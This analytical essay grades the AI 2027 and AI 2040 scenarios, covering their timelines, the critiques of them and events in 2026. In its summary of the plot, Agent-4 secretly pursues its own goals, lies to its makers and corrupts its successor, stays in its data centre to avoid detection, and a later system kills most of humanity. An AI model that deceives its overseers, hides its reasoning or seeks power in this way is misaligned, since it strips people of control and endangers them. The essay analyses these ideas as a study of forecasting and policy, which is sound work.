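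In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins over politicians and generals by giving them excellent advice. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems negotiate a peace treaty that replaces them with a common successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the goals of both systems. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its factories.

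In the slowdown ending, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow development. OpenBrain cuts the links between copies of Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and catches the copies telling contradictory lies. It then builds Safer-1, a weaker system that reasons in English so that people can read its plans. The President gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power, and by April 2028 a series of better-aligned successors has reached superintelligence. DeepCent's misaligned system secretly betrays China in return for a share of outer space. Around 2030 a drone-assisted coup topples the Chinese government. Most people live comfortably, and AI 2027 leaves open whether the small committee in charge of the AI systems ever gives up its power.

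### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and repeatedly asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of wargame, and collected comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. Five research supplements cover when AI could automate coding, how fast AI would progress afterwards, computing power, security, and the goals AI systems might develop.

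They wrote the second ending differently. A note by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, explains that it was harder because the authors were now trying to reach a good outcome. The race ending is therefore exploratory, while the slowdown ending leans towards the normative, since its authors knew where it had to finish. They also insist that it is not a recommendation and that they disapprove of many of the choices in it. (They published a scenario that does recommend a policy, *AI 2040*, in July 2026.)

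### Should anyone judge a forecast as a scenario?

AI 2027 states that its goal is predictive accuracy, which is a reasonable basis for objecting to most of the grades below. On this view, differentiation and challenge are irrelevant, because a forecast doesn't need a structurally different alternative and is no worse for matching what readers already expect. It should be judged on whether its dates and numbers come true and whether its probabilities were sensible. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose a single path partly so that people could check later who had been right, and they offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

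One reason to judge AI 2027 by scenario criteria is that its story gives no probabilities for the theft, the vote or either ending, so nobody will be able to score those parts as forecasts even in 2031. The supplements do give probabilities for some technical milestones. AI 2027 acknowledges that it depicts one of many possible futures. Its stated aims include noticing questions its authors had overlooked and starting a public conversation about steering towards better outcomes, which are the usual reasons for writing scenarios.

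*AI 2027* can sensibly be divided into forecasts and a scenario. The forecasts are its dated, measurable claims, which can be checked against events. The scenario is the plot that connects them, whatever its authors call it. Internal consistency, explicit uncertainty and traceability matter for both, since a forecast that contradicts itself, for example, cannot come true. Poor grades for differentiation or challenge count against *AI 2027* only as a scenario.

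### Three assumptions, tested in pairs

Much of the plot depends on the assumptions that AI systems do research so fast that people can't keep up without their help, that the best of these systems works against its makers, and that DeepCent is close enough behind that OpenBrain could lose its lead by pausing.

AI 2027's assumptions about speed and rivalry are compatible. In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and its AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain. At that pace, OpenBrain makes 50 months of ordinary progress in two months. DeepCent would need five months to cover the same ground, or somewhat less, because its multiplier would rise as it caught up. OpenBrain could therefore pause for more than two months before losing its lead, although nobody on the committee mentions this. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent still draws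 level by December because OpenBrain has replaced Agent-4, whose multiplier had reached 70, with Safer-1, whose multiplier is barely 20.

Rivalry and betrayal fit together less well. In October, the less worried researchers and executives argue that OpenBrain can't stop because China is two months behind and a treaty is unlikely. That same month, China joins several other countries in calling for a pause. In November, in the race ending, the Chinese leader is frightened by his experts' warnings about misalignment and offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty. The Americans refuse, this time because they are winning. This is not a contradiction, since governments sometimes keep a policy when their reasons for it change, but the race ending depends on American officials refusing the one offer that could have stopped it.

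AI 2027 doesn't fully reconcile OpenBrain's reliance on Agent-4 for speed with Agent-4's betrayal. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gathers enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down and restarts older models, such as Agent-3, to continue the work. But according to a footnote, OpenBrain enlists Agent-4's help to train Safer-1, because research now moves too fast for unassisted people. The training may have begun before the shutdown, but AI 2027 doesn't say so. Even with that timing, Agent-4 helps build a successor in this ending, apparently without corrupting it, though it corrupts its successor in the other ending. AI 2027 partly explains the difference by basing Safer-1 on the older Agent-2 and having it think in English, which would make sabotage easier to spot.

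The race ending meets the criterion of internal consistency. The slowdown ending only partly meets it, because "AI 2027" never explains what Agent-4 did to Safer-1 or why Agent-4 failed to do more.

### One fork and many footnotes

The story branches once, at the committee's vote. In their notes and appendices, Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss several other uncertainties that matter at least as much as the outcome of that vote.

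The pace of progress is one uncertainty in the scenario. During 2027, the story's AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so the events of that year might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Five years would leave time for elections, new laws and several generations of safety research.

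Another is whether people can read an AI system's reasoning. Current language models do much of their reasoning in words. In March 2027 OpenBrain adopts "neuralese", in which a model passes long lists of numbers back to itself, carrying perhaps a thousand times more information from one step to the next. Researchers can then no longer simply read its reasoning. AI 2027 says that if the first systems to automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

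AI 2027 also says it is very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4. In that case there would be no memo, no vote and only one ending. It treats Agent-4's goals as uncertain too, and says it is quite plausible that such a system would care about people to some extent.

A group following the standard routine of intuitive logics would probably have built its scenarios around two of these unknowns, such as pace and readable reasoning. *AI 2027* partly meets the criterion of explicit uncertainty. It openly states its uncertainties, and for readable reasoning it even states which way the story would change. But it includes no version of events in which the takeoff, the climb from automated coding to superintelligence, is slow.

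The date caused a separate misunderstanding. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the authors' *modal* year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the single year they considered most likely. AGI is roughly AI that can do whatever people can. Their *median* dates, by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035. The two measures differ when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to the years before 2027, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and smaller shares to many later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only 28%.

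The AI Futures Project originally explained the medians in a footnote and later moved the explanation to the foreword, where it stated in a November 2025 note that 2027 was the mode. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises a further correction from January 2026, in which the authors said that the media had misreported their views and that they had never been confident of AGI in 2027. The misreporting is partly understandable, because an appendix describes the full progression to superhuman ability during 2027 as roughly the authors' median guess. They may have meant how long the progression would take, but a reader could easily think they meant when it would happen.

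### Two endings, one set of premises

Both endings share everything up to October 2027, including the single dominant American company, the theft and the speed of progress. They also share much of what follows. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in one and in April 2028 in the other. In both, robot factories spread through special economic zones. The American and Chinese systems make a deal that they hide from at least one government, and they design a joint successor called Consensus-1 in each ending. Both endings use almost identical wording to describe people happily losing their jobs.

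The two endings differ mainly in whether the American AI is loyal. That difference would satisfy the lenient rule in *Polyscene* but not Wilson's definition, which rules out variations on one base case. The slowdown ending also raises the question of who gives orders to an obedient superintelligence, which doesn't arise in the race ending. But both endings start from the same premises and involve the same industrial boom, so they do not meet the criterion of differentiation.

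*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a story on the AI Futures Project's blog, changes one premise of *AI 2027*. In the new story, two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain, because several real companies were competing for the lead by the start of 2026. It was published nine months after the original, so it doesn't affect the grade.

### The timelines model and titotal's critique

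Readers can trace many of the story's figures. For example, OpenBrain pays about $4 billion for people to record themselves doing long tasks, and a note breaks this down into 20,000 workers paid $100 an hour for 2,000 hours each. The most important date, March 2027 for an AI system that outperforms the best programmers, is harder to trace. It relies on measurements by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a software task can take a skilled person before AI systems usually fail at it. This "time horizon" doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. The forecast also depends on the possibility that the doublings would keep getting faster.

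titotal, a pseudonymous critic on the forum LessWrong, examined the model behind this forecast. According to Future Scouting, titotal found that it made each doubling 10% shorter than the one before, without justifying that figure or treating it as uncertain. The choice matters a great deal. If the first doubling takes time T, the total time for all the later ones as well is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

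If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The first ten doublings, which multiply it by about a thousand, take 26 months, compared with 40 if every doubling took four months. If each doubling is 5% shorter instead, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months. Nobody has measured this percentage, and a modest change in it can move the forecast by years.

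The AI 2027 team took titotal's critique seriously. Future Scouting reports that they moved their median estimates about 1.5 years later, though they still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. They published a new model in December 2025. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree about whether time horizons should double faster over time, and the forecast date depends heavily on the answer. Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the work of programmers at AI companies. They have therefore accepted much of titotal's argument about the original method, although this doesn't show that the date was wrong.

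Future Scouting also accuses AI 2027 of ignoring the chips, data centres and electricity that its story requires. This is unfair, because AI 2027 estimates each side's chips, power supply and share of the world's computing power, and devotes a whole supplement to the subject, though its numbers are open to dispute.

*AI 2027* partly meets the criterion of traceability. It is much better documented than most scenarios, but it does not justify its assumption of accelerating doublings, on which its best-known date partly depends.

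### Marcus and the weight of the narrative

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that AI 2027 persuades readers through narrative technique rather than forecasting. In his view, the graphs and citations make a thriller look like science. He says each Agent is more impressive than the last, but the scenario doesn't show how anyone would build it. Where the technical story is thin, he argues, the scenario switches to politics, so readers learn about Agent-3 from a presidential briefing instead of an account of how it works. He also complains that AI 2027 doesn't give probabilities for the necessary steps or analyse alternatives.

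Marcus is right that the story lacks probabilities, and the switch to politics he points out is easy to find. His complaint about mechanisms is weaker. He dismisses neuralese as science fiction, but the technique already exists. An appendix explains how it works and why leading companies had probably not adopted it, and cites a 2024 paper in which researchers at Meta tried it. AI 2027's forecast that neuralese's benefits will outweigh its drawbacks by April 2027 is a guess and could be wrong.

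His arithmetic is even weaker. He assumes the story needs eight independent conditions, gives each a 5% chance, which he calls generous, and multiplies them to get about 4 in 100 billion. With 50% for each condition the answer would be 0.4%, and with 80% it would be 17%, so the result mostly reflects the number he chose. The conditions also aren't independent, since a company that has automated its programming is much more likely to automate the rest of its research. And, as with any detailed story, the product is the chance of this particular path, not the chance of AI takeover.

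Kokotajlo and colleagues had already answered part of the objection in AI 2027. They write that they could have claimed, without giving details, that a sufficiently intelligent system would find some way to win, but that the project would then have lost much of its value. Being concrete forced them to say what the system would do, which gave critics something to attack. This is a good reason to write a detailed story, but it doesn't explain why the main text has no probabilities. The team's later models don't answer the objection either, because they forecast how fast AI will improve, not whether it will betray anyone.

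Given what people knew in April 2025, the events up to the vote meet the plausibility criterion. Most of the technical steps extend a measured trend or a published technique, and the main actors, including Agent-4, have believable motives. AI 2027 traces Agent-4's goals through each stage of its training. The slowdown ending meets the criterion only partly. By January 2028, three months after the vote, OpenBrain has found a training method that gives an AI system the right goals. AI 2027 lists techniques that might contribute, but it doesn't show why they would succeed so quickly after years of failure, and it acknowledges that the ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions.

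### Whom the story challenges

*AI 2027* addresses people who are tempted to dismiss superintelligence as hype, but policymakers are also an audience. Marcus notes that Vice President JD Vance has said he read it. Marcus also observes that the United States had passed almost no legislation on the risks of AI, which suggests that most policymakers did not consider those risks urgent. Those who did take advanced AI seriously often assumed that the first country to build it would control it.

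AI 2027 meets the criterion of challenge for policymakers because its race ending gives them reason to doubt that winning the race would keep them in control. America wins, but its officials lose control because of what they did to win. They also learn of the danger late, because OpenBrain keeps its best systems for internal use and tells the government only what it chooses.

Marcus worries about the opposite effect, that a plot about Chinese theft and a two-month lead will encourage hawks on both sides. His worry is reasonable, and the slowdown ending gives more reason for it than he says. In that ending, America slows down briefly, concentrates its computing power, still wins, and effectively controls a world government. A hawk could accept the pause and keep every other belief. But Marcus goes too far when he says that AI 2027 never considers cooperation with China. In the scenario, diplomats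 discuss a joint research project and an international inspection agency, though the two governments then do nothing.

Readers who were already worried about AI would find most of the story familiar. Many of them expected rapid self-improvement, hidden misalignment and reckless competition, and neither ending gives them reason to reconsider. The story departs from their usual picture in one way. AI 2027 notes that in earlier takeover stories the AI system often escapes from its data centre. Agent-4 stays, because escaping would risk discovery and its makers are about to give it more power anyway. Readers who had planned mainly to prevent escapes would have to rethink their plans. The scenario partly meets the criterion for this audience, but it doesn't challenge the belief that progress will be fast.

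### The record so far

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the first months of the story with what happened. It gives each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
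| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Time horizon for 80% success, against the model's central path | Pace of 1 | Pace of 1.04 |
| The same, against the graph originally published | Pace of 1 | Pace of 0.66 |

The last two rows differ because the published graph contained an error, which the authors acknowledge. They estimated that overall progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging all the individual predictions, instead of grouping them by category first, would have given 75%, but they considered that a worse measure. In July 2026, with more data, they revised the overall figure to about 75%. They also judged that most of the descriptive predictions were on pace. Because they graded their own work, their results deserve some suspicion, particularly for the descriptive predictions, but they published the numerical predictions and results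 in a spreadsheet that others can check.

In the story, takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. If events move at 65% of the story's pace, dividing both figures by 0.65 gives a takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029, the range Lifland and Kokotajlo give. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo put takeoff somewhat later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, before any revision.

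Evidence from outside the team also pointed to progress that was fast but slower than in the story. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. That was roughly 50% faster, without any very large jumps. (Ryan Greenblatt later became one of the authors of *AI 2040*.)

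The authors' forecasts then moved back towards the scenario's timeline. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 he still gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

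METR's assessment of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, changed this in November 2026. With access to internal data, METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude from this that AI is multiplying overall progress by about 1.7, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

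They support the new date with several rough methods. Extrapolating the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on the share of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and doing the same with staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The date in the story is August 2027.

The five-month lead is less certain than the central estimate suggests. On METR's lowest figure, progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it is multiplying overall progress by about 1.24. The scenario had already reached that level in early 2026, when AI made algorithmic progress, which is half of overall progress, 1.5 times as fast. Reality would then be more than half a year behind the scenario. The estimate also covers only one company, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic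 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

Even so, this is strong evidence against the view that the story's pace was absurd. Marcus was right to doubt that AI would be "great" at helping with research by the end of 2025, since the authors themselves graded this help as behind schedule. He also wrote that *AI 2027* almost certainly underestimated the time left to prepare for general intelligence, by years if not decades. That position was reasonable in 2025 but is much harder to defend now.

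The authors' model also did poorly. Three months before the assessment, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. The story was closer to events than the team's later, more careful modelling, perhaps because the authors understood something they had left out of their equations, or perhaps because they were lucky.

Nearly all of this evidence is about speed. Benchmark scores and research multipliers can show that the first steps in the causal chain were plausible, and anyone who gave the story a low grade because automated research seemed decades away should reconsider. They can't show whether a system like Agent-4 would deceive its makers, whether anyone would catch it, or how a committee would vote. Accuracy also doesn't change the other grades. Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in August 2027, as forecast, the two endings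 will still share their premises, and the footnote about Agent-4 will still contradict the text above it.

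## AI 2040: a scenario written to recommend a policy

Four of the five people who wrote *AI 2027* published a second long scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt in July 2026. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow down AI development and inspect each other's data centres, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the scenario as a recommendation and not a prediction, which makes it normative, though they consider it "plausible enough to aim for".

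### From the 2028 election to 2040

The story begins much like AI 2027. In 2027, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. By the 2028 presidential election, according to the blog of the company SmarterX, the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget and AI is the main issue. The candidates offer competing plans, and the winner chooses Plan A. Of the alternatives, Plan B would fight China with an American-led coalition, Plan C would use up America's lead to gain time, and Plan S would halt the development of more capable AI for at least a few years.

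Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing chips, and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. Only a few companies design or make such chips. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors could trace many of the others through sales records. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.

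| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China reach their agreement and pause |
| January 2030 | They resume building more capable systems, confident that they can prevent theft of the models |
| Early 2030s | They raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities step by step; economic output grows by about 85% in a year |
| 2033 | Americans start to receive a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 a year |
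| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at systems that match the best human experts, and these work on alignment |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans still have paid work |
| 2040 | Governments give AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers; superintelligence follows |

Kokotajlo reduces the plan to four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from late July. Governments should buy time, make companies publish their AI research, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the progress reversible. The last principle is needed because computing power keeps growing during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, a new race would be much faster than the old one. The scenario's solution is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its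 own in Canada, so that each can destroy the other's without starting a world war. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps renewing their permission to run.

AI 2040 advises against going much slower than this. Alexander points out that arms control treaties often break down. The nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, lasted barely two years. Someone could also use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss to build a dangerous system in somewhat more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, an AI project will eventually need so little hardware that nobody can find it.

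### What the recommendation has to show

"AI 2040" presents governments' adoption of Plan A as a recommendation and the effects that follow as predictions. Alexander adds that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably, which includes cheating when it benefits them.

The standard of plausibility therefore differs across parts of the story. America's decisions only have to be possible, so congressional gridlock is a weak objection to the scenario, even if it would be a serious obstacle to carrying out the plan. China's decisions need believable motives. The consequences, from economic growth to the durability of the treaty, must be as plausible as the events of any exploratory scenario, because the case for the policy depends on them.

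Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that will probably not listen. He and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, and he sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. These figures give a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. A low probability is not a defect in a detailed story.

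However, a recommended policy has to be better than its alternatives, and AI 2040 covers those less fully. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026) says that nobody has publicly worked out a rival proposal as a story in nearly as much depth. He would like to see this done for an indefinite halt, for limits on countries' stocks of chips, for a single international project, and for a version in which America regulates its own companies first. The five plans in AI 2040 differ in structure, as the differentiation criterion requires, but the scenario partly meets the criterion because it develops only one plan fully. For example, it describes the downsides of Plan A in detail but leaves readers to guess at those of Plan S.

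### Scenario scrutiny

The authors chose a story partly to test their own policy. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains the method. The author writes a plausible sequence of events in which the proposal makes the world better, and asks at every step what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that each actor has already done whatever serves its interests best, given what the others are doing. If a government in the story could gain by breaking a promise and doesn't, the author has to explain why.

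The project lists six faults that this should expose. They correspond fairly well to the criteria of foresight research, though the project doesn't make the comparison.

| Fault | The project's example | Nearest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Applause lights, or appeals to values with no content | "Democratic, multinational" development of AI, with no account of how it would work | Plausibility: there is no causal chain to examine |
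| Bad analogies | Retraining workers, as after earlier waves of automation, when AI can also do the new jobs | Challenge: the analogy is something readers take for granted |
| Unexamined consequences | "Beat China", with no idea of what to do after winning | Traceability: nobody can follow the policy to its promised result |
| Optimistic assumptions and ignored incentives | A treaty whose members never look for a way out | Plausibility, for the motives; explicit uncertainty, for the "what if?" questions |
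| Inconsistencies | A pause that relies on missing technology | Internal consistency |
| Missing what matters | Legal liability for AI companies, in a world about to lose control of AI | Relevance, which appears on other researchers' lists |

Nothing in the list corresponds to differentiation because, as the project openly explains, scenario planning explores many possibilities while scenario scrutiny strengthens one plan. A plan can pass this test and still fail in every future left out of the scrutiny.

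The inconsistency in the table comes from the team's work on AI 2040. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI system that could outperform the best programmers. They then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking what the other side's data centres were doing, and much of that technology did not exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that sped up the production of COVID-19 vaccines.

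Adding a programme to develop verification equipment is backcasting from the treaty to the technology it needs. That need was easy to overlook in an abstract proposal for a "verified pause", because the word "verified" assumes that the technology exists. Writing the story also changed what the team wants governments to do now. If the equipment takes one to two years to develop, as Alexander reports, and the treaty is due in 2029, work has to begin by 2027 or 2028. An author can easily make a story consistent by adding a programme, but that does not show the programme would succeed. A supplement on verification addresses that question. According to 80,000 Hours, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

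One reader objected on the AI Futures Project's blog that governments don't follow their incentives, and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example. The project replied that equilibrium is only a sanity check, and that needing a major actor to behave against its interests counts against a plan unless there is an argument that the actor will behave that way. This standard counts against AI 2040 from the start, because its American government is wiser than the project expects any real one to be.

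### The costs of telling a story

AI 2040 acknowledges four drawbacks of using a scenario to recommend a policy. A story doesn't show which parts its authors are sure of or which details the plan depends on. It takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writing it can make authors more confident even though they are still confused about whatever they skipped. They may also become attached to one future, which may be unlikely even if it is their best guess.

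AI 2040 avoids false confidence better than the other scenarios. It gives unflattering odds, and Kokotajlo says that, all things considered, he does not expect people to solve the alignment problem in time. More than a dozen supplements cover the plan's assumptions, secret AI projects, verification and the possible decline of the deal. Larsen gives a range with his estimate of how much computing power affects the speed of AI progress. The scenario meets the criteria of explicit uncertainty and traceability, which AI 2027 only partly met.

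Readers still have trouble telling which details of the scenario matter to the plan. The plan doesn't depend on the year in the title. Alexander says that superintelligence follows soon after the 2040 handover only "for narrative flow", and that if the AI systems asked for time until 2100 to be certain, people should give it to them. Larsen writes that development need not resume in January 2030, but that the plan does depend to some extent on the countries eventually agreeing on whether they can prevent theft of the models. He published this the day after the scenario, in a post that most readers of the story will never see.

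Less than three weeks after publication, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He reasons that Chinese progress relies largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. The change suggests that the authors have not become attached to the one future they described. Their readers may be less flexible, because 90% of the detail is in the version that starts with a treaty.

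### Would either country sign?

Friedman criticizes the bargain itself in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that a common danger does not settle who keeps the technological lead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a treaty that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. If he is right, there may be no treaty that both governments would accept, and better inspection equipment would not help.

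Alexander replies that China also fears disruption and loss of control and, because it is behind, would be better off with an enforced tie. Kokotajlo addresses the American side in a version of his interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He says that a country's own AI is far more likely to turn against it than its nuclear weapons are to explode by accident. He adds that superintelligence could end American democracy from within, which a nuclear arsenal could not. He compares the agreement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose staffs coordinated constantly although the two countries spied on each other and had recently been close to enemies.

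These are good reasons for an American citizen to want the deal, but they are weaker evidence that American leaders would want it, since some of them would gain the power that the deal takes away. The wartime comparison also favors the scenario, because Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, so neither government had to be persuaded that the threat was real. Friedman's objection hardly weakens AI 2040 as a normative story, which can assume a generous America, but it matters for whether an actual government can use the plan.

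Csaba Tóth, a reader who admired the scenario, raised a different political problem in a comment on the authors' announcement. He wrote that politicians regard AI and China as separate issues and would connect them only if they had already accepted the AI safety community's view of a race to superintelligence. He also thought the scenario should have included a branch in which the American government takes over the AI companies, since it could draw on legal precedents and plenty of public anger. This criticism fairly applies the authors' own method, because a president who believed in superintelligence would have an obvious incentive to seize control of it.

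### Would either country enforce it?

Tom Davidson's critique, Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, is harder to answer, because it concerns the part of the story that the authors offer as prediction. The deal holds back software while computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson takes from the authors the estimate that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement of AI by AI, about five times faster. If the deal collapses, the speed-up is

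in 2033: 5² = 25

in 2040: 5⁴ = 625

An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Larsen's own estimate is a factor of 6 for each tenfold change, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Across that range, the 2040 explosion would last between two hours and two and a half days. These durations are rough, because they extrapolate an estimate for one tenfold change across four, but even two and a half days would leave no time for a summit.

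Enforcement then depends on the threat to destroy data centres, and Davidson doubts that a government would carry it out. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation and therefore does not strike first. The same logic would discourage the strike needed to enforce the treaty. If America cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would lose its own, and both countries would lose most of their automated industry. By 2040 in the story, America has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. The reserves that would survive are split as they were before the deal, with 80% for America and 8% for China. By enforcing the treaty, China would go from a little over half of America's computing power to a tenth of it.

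America's threat to punish China is more believable on the same numbers, because carrying it out would improve America's relative position. The arrangement therefore deters China, the weaker country, better than it deters America. Davidson suggests giving the decision to reliable AI systems that would bomb the data centres without human approval. That would solve the hesitation, but people would have to trust AI with an act of war years before doing so is considered safe in the scenario.

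Davidson also notes a problem that arises once more than two countries reach the frontier. If some of Europe's data centres are within reach of American forces and others within reach of Chinese forces, America can no longer stop Europe alone and has to trust China to do its share. The plan's third principle is to let more countries catch up, but its enforcement scheme was meant to make trust unnecessary. These aims conflict unless every large data centre is within reach of both powers. AI 2040 therefore only partly meets the criterion of internal consistency. It also only partly meets the criterion of plausibility, because the search for chips is believable but the scenario does not give China a sufficient motive to enforce the agreement.

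Davidson is sympathetic to the plan overall and thinks it reduces the risk of AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. He would reverse its order, stopping the growth of computing power and letting software improve slowly. Governments could later add chips if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to dismantle chips they had already paid for. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily, and that large models that reason in readable language are probably safer than small ones that don't. Larsen welcomed the idea as a subject for another scenario.

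### Readers who don't share the premise

Many objections to AI 2040 are about whether superintelligence is close, but Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument weak even for a reader who accepts the technological one. Some of the scenario's figures do look inconsistent. The citizen's dividend rises 64-fold, from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, although countries limit growth to one doubling a year, which would allow output to rise only fourfold in that time. AI 2040 ties the dividend to computing power and adjusts it for collapsing prices, so the figures may be consistent, but few readers will work out why.

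Alexander accepts that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan doesn't matter. The scenario does not meet the criterion of challenge for officials who doubt that superintelligence is coming, because it starts from the belief they reject. It does challenge officials who expect superintelligence and assume that their only choice is to win, because they learn how two governments could check on each other without trust and that the economy could grow by 85% a year during a "slowdown".

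AI 2040 also challenges people who want to stop AI development altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes a stricter approach and includes the full text of a treaty that would hold until superintelligence can be developed safely. The paper acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would be costly for industry and financial markets. AI 2040 raises another risk, that a long halt may collapse before anyone has used the time well.

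### What happened in 2026

The two governments began talks sooner than a sceptic might have expected. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that, after a summit that month, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control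 of military SI* (November 2026).

These announcements count against the claim that the two governments will not discuss the subject, and a standing channel is a small version of the constant contact Kokotajlo has in mind. But none of them commits either country to slow down, declare its chips or admit inspectors. Neither side has yet given up anything that would affect the race, so Friedman's question about who would concede what remains open, though an answer isn't needed in the scenario until 2029.

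OpenAI's pauses provide evidence about companies. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

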